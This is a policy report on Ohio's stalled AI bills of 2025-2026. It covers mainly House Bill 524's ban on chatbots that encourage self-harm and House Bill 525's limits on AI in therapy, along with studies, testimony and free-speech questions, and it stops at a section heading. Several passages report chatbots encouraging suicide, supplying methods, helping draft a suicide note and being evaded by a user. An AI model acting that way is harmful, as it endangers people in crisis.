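# Ohio's stalled artificial intelligence bills of 2025 and 2026

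## What was stalled, and how a bill becomes law in Ohio

The Ohio General Assembly, the state's legislature, has a 99-member House of Representatives and a 33-member Senate. Each General Assembly lasts two years, and the 136th covers 2025 and 2026. Its members have introduced dozens of bills on artificial intelligence (AI), according to *AI in high schools in identity theft and in porn among bills*, a February 2026 news story that the Ohio House republished. Some would punish companies whose chatbots urge users to hurt themselves. Others deal with deepfakes, which are images, video or recordings made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. One would declare that no AI system can be a legal person.

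On 9 November 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio had "no substantial" AI regulations and that lawmakers of both parties were trying to change that before a December deadline. Three days later, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026) reported that eight AI bills were pending in the House Technology and Innovation Committee, crediting the count to the Ohio Capital Journal, a nonprofit news site. The committee's chairman, Republican Rep. Thad Claggett, said none of them was ready for a vote before the legislature's mid-December deadline.

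The legislature's schedule sets that deadline, though the constitution would allow votes until the end of the month. The weeks between a November election and the end of a two-year legislature are called the lame-duck session, and Ohio's are often busy. Abortion, gun rights and data centers dominated the 2026 session, according to *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end* (Buchanan, 2026). Republicans also had a reason to hurry, since a Democrat was about to replace Gov. Mike DeWine, a Republican. *Republicans in Ohio Senate send controversial abortion-related bills to DeWine* (Ingles, 2026) describes them pushing abortion bills through before the handover. So the General Assembly was still passing contested laws that November.

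### The bills in the committee

Claggett's committee handles much besides AI. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation Committee Bills* includes proposals on a state cryptocurrency reserve, digital driver's licenses, the right to repair electronics and the purchase of foreign drones. Sources differ on which bills count as "AI bills". In November 2025 Claggett put the committee's number at about 15 in an interview for *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*, an article on the House's website. *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, from the tracking site LegiList, listed ten measures across both chambers in March 2026, including a school-safety bill called Alyssa's Law but not House Bill 524, the main chatbot bill.

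The table below lists five AI bills that legislative records place in Claggett's committee. It is not the reporters' own list of eight, and it is shorter because it leaves out any bill whose place in this committee is uncertain. The hearing dates come from the Ohio House's pages for *House Bill 185*, *House Bill 469*, *House Bill 524* and *House Bill 628*, and the entry for the fifth bill comes from LegiList's *HB 813*. A hearing is a committee meeting at which members hear witnesses on a bill, amend it or vote on it.

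| Bill | Primary sponsors | Purpose | Committee hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Bill 185 | Adam Mathews (R), Ty Mathews (R) | Govern the use of a person's likeness and ban certain deepfakes | Five, from 20 May 2025 to 2 June 2026 |
| House Bill 469 | Thad Claggett (R) | Declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood | Three by June 2026, all in October and November 2025 |
| House Bill 524 | Christine Cockley (D), Ty Mathews (R) | Penalize entities whose AI models suggest self-harm or harm to others | Five, from 4 November 2025 to 9 November 2026; a sixth on the calendar for 8 December |
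| House Bill 628 | Ty Mathews (R) | License private bodies to verify the safety of AI systems | Three by August 2026, all in March 2026 |
| House Bill 813 | Christine Cockley (D), Joseph A. Miller III (D) | Require watermarks on AI products and disclosure when an AI system acts as a human | No action listed after introduction on 13 April 2026 |

The penalties in House Bill 524 are civil, meaning that a court orders a violator to pay money to the state without a criminal conviction. Legal personhood, the subject of House Bill 469, is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which includes being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Corporations have it, though they are not human. The private bodies in House Bill 628 are independent verification organizations, or IVOs, which would check AI systems against safety standards.

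Two facts in the table make the delay harder to explain as simple obstruction. The chairman's own bill is among those waiting. Ty Mathews, a Republican, is a sponsor of three of the five bills, and Republicans control the chamber, so these are not mainly minority-party bills that the majority has ignored.

Several other AI bills from the same session may not have been in the same committee. LegiList showed three more House bills in committee in March 2026, without naming the committee: House Bill 525 on AI in therapy, House Bill 579 on AI in health insurance, and House Bill 663, which would create a commission to study AI. Senate Bill 163 covers watermarks, AI identity fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM), meaning sexual imagery of children produced or altered with AI. It got further than most, passing the Senate in May 2026, according to ungovr's *Ohio* (2026), an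 online guide to AI law. The House had yet to act on it.

House Bill 392, the Ohio Right to Compute Act, would limit the government's power to restrict the use of computing. Claggett's committee held five hearings on it, the last on 9 June 2026 according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*, and approved it. The official text, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is headed "As Reported by the House Technology and Innovation Committee". The bill therefore should not be counted among those stuck in the committee, and its approval shows that the committee could finish work on an AI bill, at least one that restrains regulators.

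LegiList's ten also included two resolutions, one in each chamber, that urge Congress to reject a moratorium on state AI laws. Such a moratorium would be a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The resolutions would have no legal force of their own.

### From introduction to law

A bill begins when a member files it. The House's Rules and Reference Committee then sends it to a committee that deals with its subject. *HB 524*, a record from Plural Policy, another tracking service, dates House Bill 524's introduction to 15 October 2025 and its referral to Claggett's committee to 22 October. Article II of the Ohio Constitution requires each chamber to consider a bill on three different days, unless two-thirds of its members waive the rule. Introduction counts as the first consideration, referral as the second, and the vote of the full chamber as the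 third.

The committee's chairman decides whether and when a bill gets a hearing. Ohio numbers the hearings for each bill, and by custom the sponsor speaks at the first, supporters at the second, and opponents and neutral witnesses ("interested parties") at the third. The hearings on House Bill 469 followed this order. Claggett presented it on 21 October 2025, two supporters testified on 4 November, and on 13 November TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it while two other witnesses appeared as interested parties. No rule requires a vote after a given number of hearings, and House Bill 185 has had five without leaving the committee.

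At this stage, members can amend the bill line by line or adopt a substitute bill, a rewritten version that replaces the original text. Much of the bargaining is reflected in substitutes, so a summary of the original text can become outdated even when the bill doesn't appear to have moved. A majority of the committee's members must then vote to report the bill, which sends it to the full House.

A favorable report does not guarantee a floor vote, since the Rules and Reference Committee also chooses which reported bills the House takes up. The wait varies, and a bill that leaders want can pass the same day it is reported. One committee reported House Bill 3, the School Bus Safety Act, on 30 April 2025, and the House passed it on 11 June, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Status Report of Legislation* (2025). Claggett's committee received House Bill 116, the Ohio Blockchain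 Basics Act, on 26 February 2025 and reported a substitute on 18 June, and the House passed the bill that day, according to LegiPlex's *Ohio House Bill HB116*.

To pass, a bill needs votes from a majority of all members elected to the chamber, not just those present. That is 50 votes in the House and 17 in the Senate. A bill that passes one chamber then goes through the same stages in the other, with that chamber's own committee, hearings and floor vote. House Bill 116 reached the Senate on 24 June and a Senate committee the next day.

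Both chambers must approve identical text. If the Senate changes a House bill, the bill goes back to the House for a concurrence vote on whether to accept the changes. If the House refuses, a conference committee with members from both chambers can draft a compromise, and each chamber then votes on it. This matters late in December, because an amendment that gains a few senators' votes also requires another House vote.

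The governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature. Ohio has no "pocket veto", which would let a governor kill a bill by not acting on it after the legislature adjourns. To stop a bill after adjournment, he must still file written objections. The General Assembly can override a veto with three-fifths of the elected members of each chamber, which is 60 in the House and 20 in the Senate. Republicans began the session with 65 House seats and 24 Senate seats, enough to pass an AI bill or override a veto of one without Democratic votes, so these bills have not stalled for lack of Democratic support.

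An ordinary law takes effect ninety days after the governor files it with the secretary of state, which gives voters time to petition for a referendum. A bill signed in the last days of December 2026 would take effect around the end of March 2027, unless it set a later date. Lawmakers can skip the wait by declaring an emergency, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The House threshold is 66 votes and Republicans hold 65 seats, so an emergency AI law would need at least one Democratic vote.

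Bills carry over from the first year of a General Assembly to the second, but any bill that has not passed both chambers when this General Assembly ends on 31 December dies. A member of the 137th General Assembly, which convenes in January 2027, could introduce the same text again, but it would get a new number and start from the first consideration. The sponsors would keep the drafting and the testimony, and perhaps some goodwill, but House Bill 524's five hearings would not formally count toward the new bill.

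If both chambers have passed a bill by 31 December, the governor can still sign it in the new year, as DeWine did in January 2025 with bills from the previous General Assembly.

The legislature's website tracks a bill's progress with nine boxes, from "Introduced In House" to "Sent To The Governor". The Ohio Legislature's pages *Regards AI-generated products, AI-systems acting as humans*, for House Bill 813, and *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, for House Bill 469, both have the first two boxes ticked. The boxes do not show hearings, so a bill with three looks the same as a bill with none, but they are a fair guide to how much remained to do in a few weeks.

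### What Ohio law already requires

Ohio does have one law written specifically about AI, which passed as part of House Bill 96, the state's two-year budget. The bill added section 3301.24 to the Ohio Revised Code. According to ungovr, the section requires the Department of Education and Workforce to publish a model policy on the use of AI in schools. It also requires every public school district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) and STEM school to adopt its own AI policy by 1 July 2026.

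DeWine signed the budget on 30 June 2025, and the state's model policy was due by the end of that year. The school section took effect on 30 September 2025, after the usual ninety-day wait. That wait does not apply to money for running the government.

The duty is light, because a district can satisfy it by adopting the state's model. *Ohio AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, a summary by the legal information site Recording Law, notes that schools must have a policy but need not use AI or teach any particular AI curriculum. The same summary describes a pilot program that funds community colleges rather than regulating AI, with five $100,000 grants a year for things like staff training, student certifications and AI software.

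The description "no substantial" regulation is mostly fair. It is more accurate than the headline that Trau's station ran in May 2026, *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations*, because the school section had by then been in force for more than seven months. But section 3301.24 imposes duties on a state department and on schools. It imposes none on companies that build or sell AI systems, and the November reports were about rules for those companies. ungovr found no Ohio statute that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, governs accountability for automated decisions, or covers the collection of data to train AI. Its guide is a secondary source and contains an error (it attaches the self-harm provisions of House Bill 524 to House Bill 525), but its count of enacted AI laws agrees with that of Axios, whose Columbus newsletter also listed the school rule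 as the one AI law in effect.

Ohio has few AI-specific statutes, but AI companies are still subject to its general laws. The state's Consumer Sales Practices Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in sales to consumers, and section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act does much the same nationally. In ungovr's reading, both cover businesses that pass off an AI agent as a person or mislead customers in automated dealings. Neither law has rules specific to AI. They do not specify what a chatbot must do when a teenager starts talking about suicide, and a court would have to decide afterwards whether a given conversation broke the law.

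Older criminal statutes can also fail to cover new conduct. Mahoning Matters reported in a 2026 story from the Ohio Capital Journal that Ohio's existing criminal law did not cover AI-generated child sexual abuse images. The attorney general and local prosecutors supported closing that gap, and nobody had publicly opposed it.

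## Penalties for chatbots that encourage self-harm, and limits on AI in therapy

House Bill 524 would create a rule specifically for AI systems' conversations with people in distress. Ohio's general consumer laws have no such rule. Christine Cockley and Ty Mathews introduced the bill in October 2025 together with House Bill 525, which deals with therapists who use AI. News reports often pair the two bills, but they apply to different people.

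### What House Bill 524 forbids

A one-sentence ban in section 109.961 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 524* would prohibit any person from developing or deploying in Ohio an AI model or application "that encourages any user" to self-harm or harm another person. Most of the other sections deal with enforcement.

"Person" in Ohio law includes corporations, and the bill defines "deploy" as either making a model or application available to consumers in Ohio or integrating one into software or a business workflow. So the ban would apply to OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT to Ohioans, and to a furniture store that puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The ban has no minimum company size and no exemption for researchers, and it protects adults as well as children. The bill's definition of an AI model covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs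 that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which probably includes a system that recommends videos.

The bill is less clear about companies that supply models to other businesses. It defines a "developer" as anyone who develops a model that ends up in use in Ohio, but the ban doesn't use that word. It applies to people who develop or deploy "in this state". If an Ohio game studio builds a talking character on a California company's model, the studio has deployed it. The California company could argue that it developed the model in California and didn't deploy it at all. A court might well reject that argument, but adding a clause to the bill would prevent it.

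This matters because outside developers can get a less guarded model than consumers do. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five models in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times on the consumer website and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products. The models directly answered questions that clinicians had rated very high risk 4.6% of the time on the consumer sites and 24.8% of the time through the API. A direct answer is not always harmful, and the API tests used no added instructions or filters, which a careful developer would supply. If a developer failed to add them, House Bill 524 would leave some doubt about who was responsible for the result.

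The harder word to interpret is "encourages", which the bill does not define. It clearly covers a chatbot that tells a user to go ahead with a suicide plan. It is much less certain that it covers one that agrees life is hopeless, answers a factual question about methods, drafts a farewell note on request, or plays a violent character in a story the user is writing. The bill's official title refers to models that "suggest" harm, which sounds like a lower bar. But titles don't normally control the meaning of an Ohio statute, so the operative word would be "encourages".

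The bill also does not define "harming another person." It limits self-harm to attempts to injure oneself physically, including suicide, but does not limit harm to others to physical injury. Read literally, the ban could apply to a chatbot that urges a user to ruin a rival's business, or to a self-defense app that teaches people to hit an attacker. The sponsors have talked only about violence, and adding the word "physically" would remove most of the ambiguity.

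The bill does not require knowledge or intent. Under Ohio law, recklessness is the default requirement for many criminal statutes that specify no mental state, but this bill creates a civil penalty, not a crime. A company could therefore be liable for output that it neither wanted nor foresaw, even if it had taken reasonable precautions and the user came to no harm. Its good faith would matter mainly when the attorney general decided whether to sue and when a judge set the penalty.

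### From complaint to penalty

Only the attorney general could enforce the ban. *H.B. 524 Bill Analysis* (Thomas, 2025), the official summary by the legislature's research staff, describes a procedure that closely resembles the one in Ohio's Consumer Sales Practices Act. If a complaint from the public or the attorney general's own inquiries give reason to believe that someone has violated the ban, or is preparing to, the attorney general could investigate, put witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence. For an AI company, that evidence could include chat logs and internal safety tests.

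A company that objects to a subpoena has 20 days to ask a court of common pleas, Ohio's main trial court, to change or cancel it. If the company ignores the subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it. The investigation stays confidential unless the company consents to disclosure or the facts come out in enforcement proceedings, so an Ohioan who complained might never learn what the attorney general found.

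Many cases would probably end at this stage. The attorney general could offer the company a chance to "cease and desist" and suspend the investigation while the company makes changes. The bill does not give the attorney general power to issue cease-and-desist orders, although several news reports, including Government Technology's *Ohio Lawmakers Seek Penalties When Chatbots Promote Self-Harm* (2025), describe it that way. Only a court could issue a legally binding order, as an injunction.

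Alternatively, the attorney general could close the investigation in return for a written assurance of voluntary compliance. The assurance could require the company to reimburse consumers, but it would not count as evidence that the company had broken the law. If the company later violated the assurance, that would be *prima facie* evidence of a violation of the law, enough to prove the case unless the company rebutted it. The attorney general could also reopen the investigation at any time.

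The attorney general could sue in a court of common pleas if talks failed, or skip talks and sue directly. Nothing in the bill requires the attorney general to try the milder measures first, although *Ohio bill threatens fines for AI chatbots that encourage harm of self* (2026), a Cleveland.com report, called the penalties "graduated". The suit could seek an injunction, damages on behalf of the Ohioans affected, and civil penalties of up to $50,000 for each violation. The attorney general would have six years from the violation to sue for damages or penalties. Penalties would go to the state's 9-8-8 Fund, which supports the suicide and crisis line reached by calling or texting 988.

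The bill would not give families a new right to sue. Mathews said in NBC 4's *Lawmakers seek to create penalties for AI models that encourage suicide* (2026) that the state should give parents "some type of recourse". Under the bill, parents could complain to an official, who might then seek damages for them. They could still sue under existing law, as some parents elsewhere have done.

The legislature's budget staff do not expect many cases. Murphy (2026) wrote in the official cost estimate, *H.B. 524 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, that the attorney general's office usually tries to resolve such complaints administratively and would stop pursuing a violator who agreed to comply. The bill includes no money for extra staff. Murphy expected the income from penalties to be "sporadic and unpredictable", so the crisis line could not base its plans on it.

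How much a losing company would owe depends on what counts as one violation, which the bill also leaves open. Suppose that a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, encouraged self-harm in three conversations with each of 40 Ohio users, in five messages per conversation.

| Unit that counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model | 1 | $50,000 |
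| Each user | 40 | $2 million |
| Each conversation | 120 | $6 million |
| Each message | 600 | $30 million |

The same conduct could cost the company $50,000 or $30 million. The wording somewhat supports the lowest count, because the bill forbids developing or deploying a model that encourages harm, and the company in the example deployed one model. The attorney general could argue that the ban protects "any user", so each user counts as a separate violation. A judge could also impose far less than the maximum on any of these counts. Still, $50,000 would be trivial for a large AI company, while $30 million could close a small one, and neither could estimate from the text how much it might owe.

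Companies with very large audiences have the most reason to care about these penalties. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a safety test for chatbots, OpenAI reported that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. If one in 10,000 of them received a reply that a court considered encouragement, that would be 120 people a week worldwide. Only a few would be in Ohio, but the number of cases there could add up over six years.

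### The testimony and the numbers behind it

Cockley and Mathews presented the bill on 4 November 2025. At the second hearing, on 3 February 2026, three supporters testified, from the Ohio Suicide Prevention Foundation, the Catholic Conference of Ohio and a group called Unite for Safe Social Media. No opponents came forward at the third hearing, on 17 February. The Ohio House of Representatives' record of the fourth hearing, on 24 March, lists one more supporter, Candace Sabers of the bi3 Fund. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee hears support and calls for broader measures on HB 524* (2026), an AI-generated summary that may contain errors, some supporters said the bill did not go far enough.

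Tony Coder, chief executive of the Ohio Suicide Prevention Foundation, said that when a child asks a chatbot about a mental health concern, "only 22% of the time the answer that was given was correct" (Ohio Capital Journal, *Ohio bill would prevent people from creating AI models that encourage users*, 2026). The press accounts do not name the research behind this figure, but it probably comes from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), which reports a matching result.

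Brewster and his colleagues tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companion apps and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager and took each chatbot through three scenarios, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, for a total of 75 conversations. Two pediatricians then rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They gave the top rating for appropriateness to 10 of the 45 conversations with companion apps (22.2%) and 25 of the 30 with general assistants (83.3%). The overall rate was 46.7%.

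If this is Coder's source, his version is much too broad. The 22% applies only to companion apps, and only a third of the conversations were about suicidal thoughts. The doctors judged whether replies were appropriate, which is not quite the same as whether they were correct. The sample was small, and no real teenagers took part. In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster also cautioned that his team had not compared the chatbots with human clinicians. Still, the gap between companion apps and general assistants is large enough to take seriously, and lawmakers would have learned more from it than from the single figure they heard.

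Coder cited a second study, which another Cleveland.com report, *Suicide prevention advocate calls for Ohio to punish AI companies* (2026), attributed to a University of Central Florida researcher. The study is *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025). Coder told the committee about a 14-year-old whom a chatbot had encouraged to die by suicide, a case that the paper's introduction includes as background. The study's own results were fairly encouraging. The researchers asked general chatbots how to help a suicidal friend, first in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024, and found that the answers had become more accurate and detailed, with more emphasis on the 988 line.

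To show how teenagers use chatbots, the bill's supporters relied on *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), from the advocacy group Common Sense Media. It reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that over half used one at least a few times a month. The Ohio Capital Journal added that 12% used AI for emotional or mental health support. According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), researchers at the University of Chicago surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. About two-thirds came from a randomly sampled panel, and the rest came from a panel that was not randomly sampled.

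The 72% may be too high. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted that this could include general tools such as ChatGPT. Michael Robb, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was probably still large.

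A later survey is more relevant to the bill. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, 63.3% had told nobody. This is a serious problem for a law that depends on complaints, because parents can't report conversations they don't know about.

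The claim about four Ohio children rests on Coder's conversations with parents. He told the committee that at least four parents had contacted him whose children had died by suicide and left notes written by AI. He called this evidence anecdotal and noted that the latest state data were from 2023, when 1,777 Ohioans of all ages died by suicide. Two weeks later, Cockley stated as fact at a press conference that at least four Ohio children had used AI to write their suicide notes. No published record identifies the cases or the chatbots. There is no reason to think Coder invented the cases, but nobody outside his foundation can check them, and they don't show that a chatbot encouraged any of the deaths.

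The four cases also show a weakness in the drafting. If a chatbot writes a suicide note at a user's request, the company's lawyers could argue that it *assisted* the user but did not *encourage* suicide. If legislators want the ban to cover these cases, they should add assistance to the text.

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Models have changed since the tests behind Coder's testimony. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and larger test, run for Singapore's media regulator with a co-author from FAR.AI, a research organization. The researchers had an AI model play six characters, from a teenager to an elderly person, each at two stages of crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. They collected 960 conversations with 8 chatbot setups, and a second AI model marked each harmful behavior, such as validating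 hopelessness or giving instructions.

The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. Among the general chatbots, Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. When a character moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps became more likely to glorify suicide, encourage it or supply methods.

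Newer models therefore show the same pattern that Brewster's team found in 2025. The implications for House Bill 524 are less clear. Even the two safest chatbots, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did something harmful in 48.3% and 46.7% of their conversations, but the researchers counted playing down a problem and standing in for professional care as harms. Few courts would call either one encouragement. The characters were also simulated, with backgrounds and language chosen for Singapore, so the percentages can't predict how often an Ohio teenager would get such replies.

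Another test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), suggests that chatbots fail most often by leaving out help. It scored 25 models on 718 conversations with user messages written by clinicians. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content. But even when models fully recognized a crisis, they left out at least one helpful step, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations. Cockley has said she wants developers to use "a mental health framework" when they build AI. Her bill would penalize encouraging self-harm, but it would not require a chatbot to mention the 988 line or take any other step to help.

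All of this evidence comes from simulations. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the research and found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their risk of suicide. One large survey gives an idea of what real users encounter. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure depends on teenagers' memories and on what they counted as encouragement. It may overstate the problem because encouragement is hard to define, which also makes the bill's wording hard to apply.

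### The Raine lawsuit

Cockley and Mathews most often mention the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. (The Ohio Capital Journal gave the year as 2024.) His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found long conversations with ChatGPT in which he had discussed killing himself. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco. According to a news report carried by This Is Tucson, they alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning and carrying out his suicide.

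The Raines' complaint relies mainly on product liability law. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that made such conversations likely and failed to warn users of the danger. According to the complaint, ChatGPT offered to write the first draft of a suicide note, a detail that the Herald-Star (2026), an Ohio newspaper, repeated in an editorial on House Bill 524. They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

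Cockley described the allegations to the committee as established facts, though no court had ruled on them when she testified. The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025) quotes her as saying that a chatbot gave Adam "detailed instructions" and discouraged him from reaching out for help. She also argued that there were "no protections in place" against such behavior. That goes too far, since the Raines could sue without any law specific to AI. A better argument for the bill is that existing law gives state officials no quick way to step in before a family has lost a child.

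The Raine case would also be hard to decide under House Bill 524. A court would have to decide whether instructions, help with a note and advice to keep quiet amount to encouragement, and how to treat the more than 100 messages telling Raine to get help. The bill doesn't provide for weighing good replies against bad ones, so one encouraging reply might violate it, however many times the chatbot had recommended a crisis line.

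### Free speech and the meaning of "encourage"

The First Amendment restricts laws that penalize speech because of its content, as a ban on encouraging self-harm does. A company facing a penalty under House Bill 524 could argue that a chatbot's replies are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. If a court agreed, Ohio would need to show that the ban served a compelling purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing suicide is a compelling purpose, but a ban with no definition of encouragement, no intent requirement and no exception for fiction would have trouble meeting the second requirement.

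In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This well-known exception to free-speech protection is hard to apply to encouraging suicide, because suicide is not a crime, many harmful conversations concern no immediate act, and it is unclear how to judge a chatbot's intentions.

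State courts have reached different results in cases against people who urged others to kill themselves. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and persuaded strangers to make plans to kill themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but left the ban on assisting it in place. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with his suicide. But prosecutors in that case had to prove that she acted recklessly and caused his death. House Bill 524 requires proof of neither, and it relies on the word "encourage," which the Minnesota court struck from that state's law. Ohio's courts don't have to follow either decision.

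Chatbot output may also fall outside free-speech protection altogether. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died in 2024 after a long virtual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company in federal court in Florida. Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling helps Ohio somewhat, but it was one trial judge's preliminary view in a private lawsuit, and a state penalty for particular content is easier to challenge than a claim that a product was badly designed.

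Vagueness is a related problem. A law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts apply that rule more strictly when speech is at stake. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading "encourage" narrowly, to mean intentionally soliciting or helping with an unlawful act. An Ohio court could try the same with House Bill 524, but it would have to read in an intent requirement that the legislature did not write and identify an unlawful act in cases of suicide. Legislators could better fix the problem themselves by penalizing a company that knew its product was encouraging self-harm, or recklessly ignored the signs, and failed to act.

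Nobody made the free-speech case against the bill in testimony up to March 2026, as all the listed witnesses supported it. The closest thing came from Rep. Ron Ferguson, a Republican on the committee, who told the sponsors that he supported the idea but wanted to work on the details before a vote. He was uneasy about letting the attorney general open an inquiry without a complaint, and said he was "a little worried as to what the bar could be". Cockley and Mathews replied that they were open to suggestions on the language.

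Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, told NBC 4 that legislators should be cautious with such a young industry. He thought any law should address "actual harms" rather than the technology itself. Mathews answered that no regulation stops his car from going 175 miles an hour, but there is a penalty if he drives that fast. He has also said that the bill targets an "activity" and does not restrict research and development.

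The comparison fairly describes the enforcement, since the bill requires no license, audit or approval before release. It fits the ban less well, because a speed limit is a number that drivers can read on a sign, and House Bill 524 has no equivalent. The bill also does not fully meet Lawson's condition, because the attorney general could seek a penalty even when no user had been harmed.

Cockley responded to doubts about feasibility by saying that AI developers are "some of the smartest people" and can find a way to make their models safe. The sponsors said some companies were already doing so. According to State Affairs' *Sponsors, advocates laud AI chatbot proposal* (2026), some had told Cockley that people review every chatbot message before it goes out, while Mathews said others use AI to check the conversations. Cockley acknowledged that human review is hardly possible for a service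 with millions of users. Mathews described the bill as a baseline that the industry understands and would welcome. The industry's silence at the hearings fits that view, but technology companies had generally opposed similar bills elsewhere, according to the Statehouse News Bureau's *Suicide prevention group backs bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Ohio* (2026).

### House Bill 525 and AI in therapy

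The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 525* would apply to psychologists, counselors, social workers and other licensed professionals who provide therapy. They could not use AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, such as a diagnosis, to communicate with clients in any therapeutic way, or to detect emotions or mental states. AI could draft a treatment plan, but only if the therapist reviewed and approved it.

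The bill would still allow AI for what it calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes, looking for trends in anonymized data and finding outside services for a client. A therapist would first need the client's written consent, stating the AI's specific purpose, and would have to sign the agreements with the software's supplier that federal health-privacy law requires. The bill puts no conditions on using AI for administrative support, a separate category that includes appointment reminders and billing.

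The boards that license therapists would handle violations. A board could fine a professional up to $10,000 for each one (Hoskins, 2025, *H.B. 525 Bill Analysis*). Religious counseling and peer support, in which people with experience of mental illness help others, are exempt. The attorney general would have no role in enforcement, and the definitions are much more precise than those in House Bill 524. A therapist who read the bill would mostly know what to avoid, but the clause on detecting emotions is less clear and could cover transcription software that labels a client's tone of voice.

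The prohibitions in House Bill 525 would apply only to licensed professionals, not to AI companies. A company without a license could keep offering Ohioans a chatbot for their depression, and teenagers could still confide in ChatGPT. Cockley's office described the bill more broadly in a press release, *Rep. Cockley Testifies in Support of House Bill 525* (Ohio House, 2026), as a measure to "prohibit the use of Artificial Intelligence for therapy services".

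Illinois closed that gap with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed on 1 August 2025. Its rules for therapists are similar. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* reports that the act bans AI from therapeutic decision-making but allows it for administrative and supplementary work. The act also regulates whoever offers the service. LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB1806* reproduces the synopsis of the original bill, under which no individual, corporation or other entity may provide or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The enacted law kept that rule and extended it to therapy over the internet by AI, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

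Even the Illinois law covers only services that amount to therapy. A company can call its product a companion or a general assistant and deny that it provides treatment, although users may treat it as a therapist. A Pennsylvania bill would instead forbid programming an AI system to provide mental health therapy, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Ohio's sponsors could borrow either approach. The definitions in House Bill 525 already resemble those in the Illinois law, so adding one paragraph would probably be enough to extend the bill to companies.

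The Ohio House's *House Bill 525* page places the bill in the House Health Committee, not Claggett's Technology and Innovation Committee. Cockley testified for it there in May 2026, seven months after she introduced it. The page shows no committee report or vote. The Health Committee has its own chairman and agenda, so whatever held up AI bills in Technology and Innovation can't by itself explain why House Bill 525 stalled.

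## The bill to deny AI systems legal personhood

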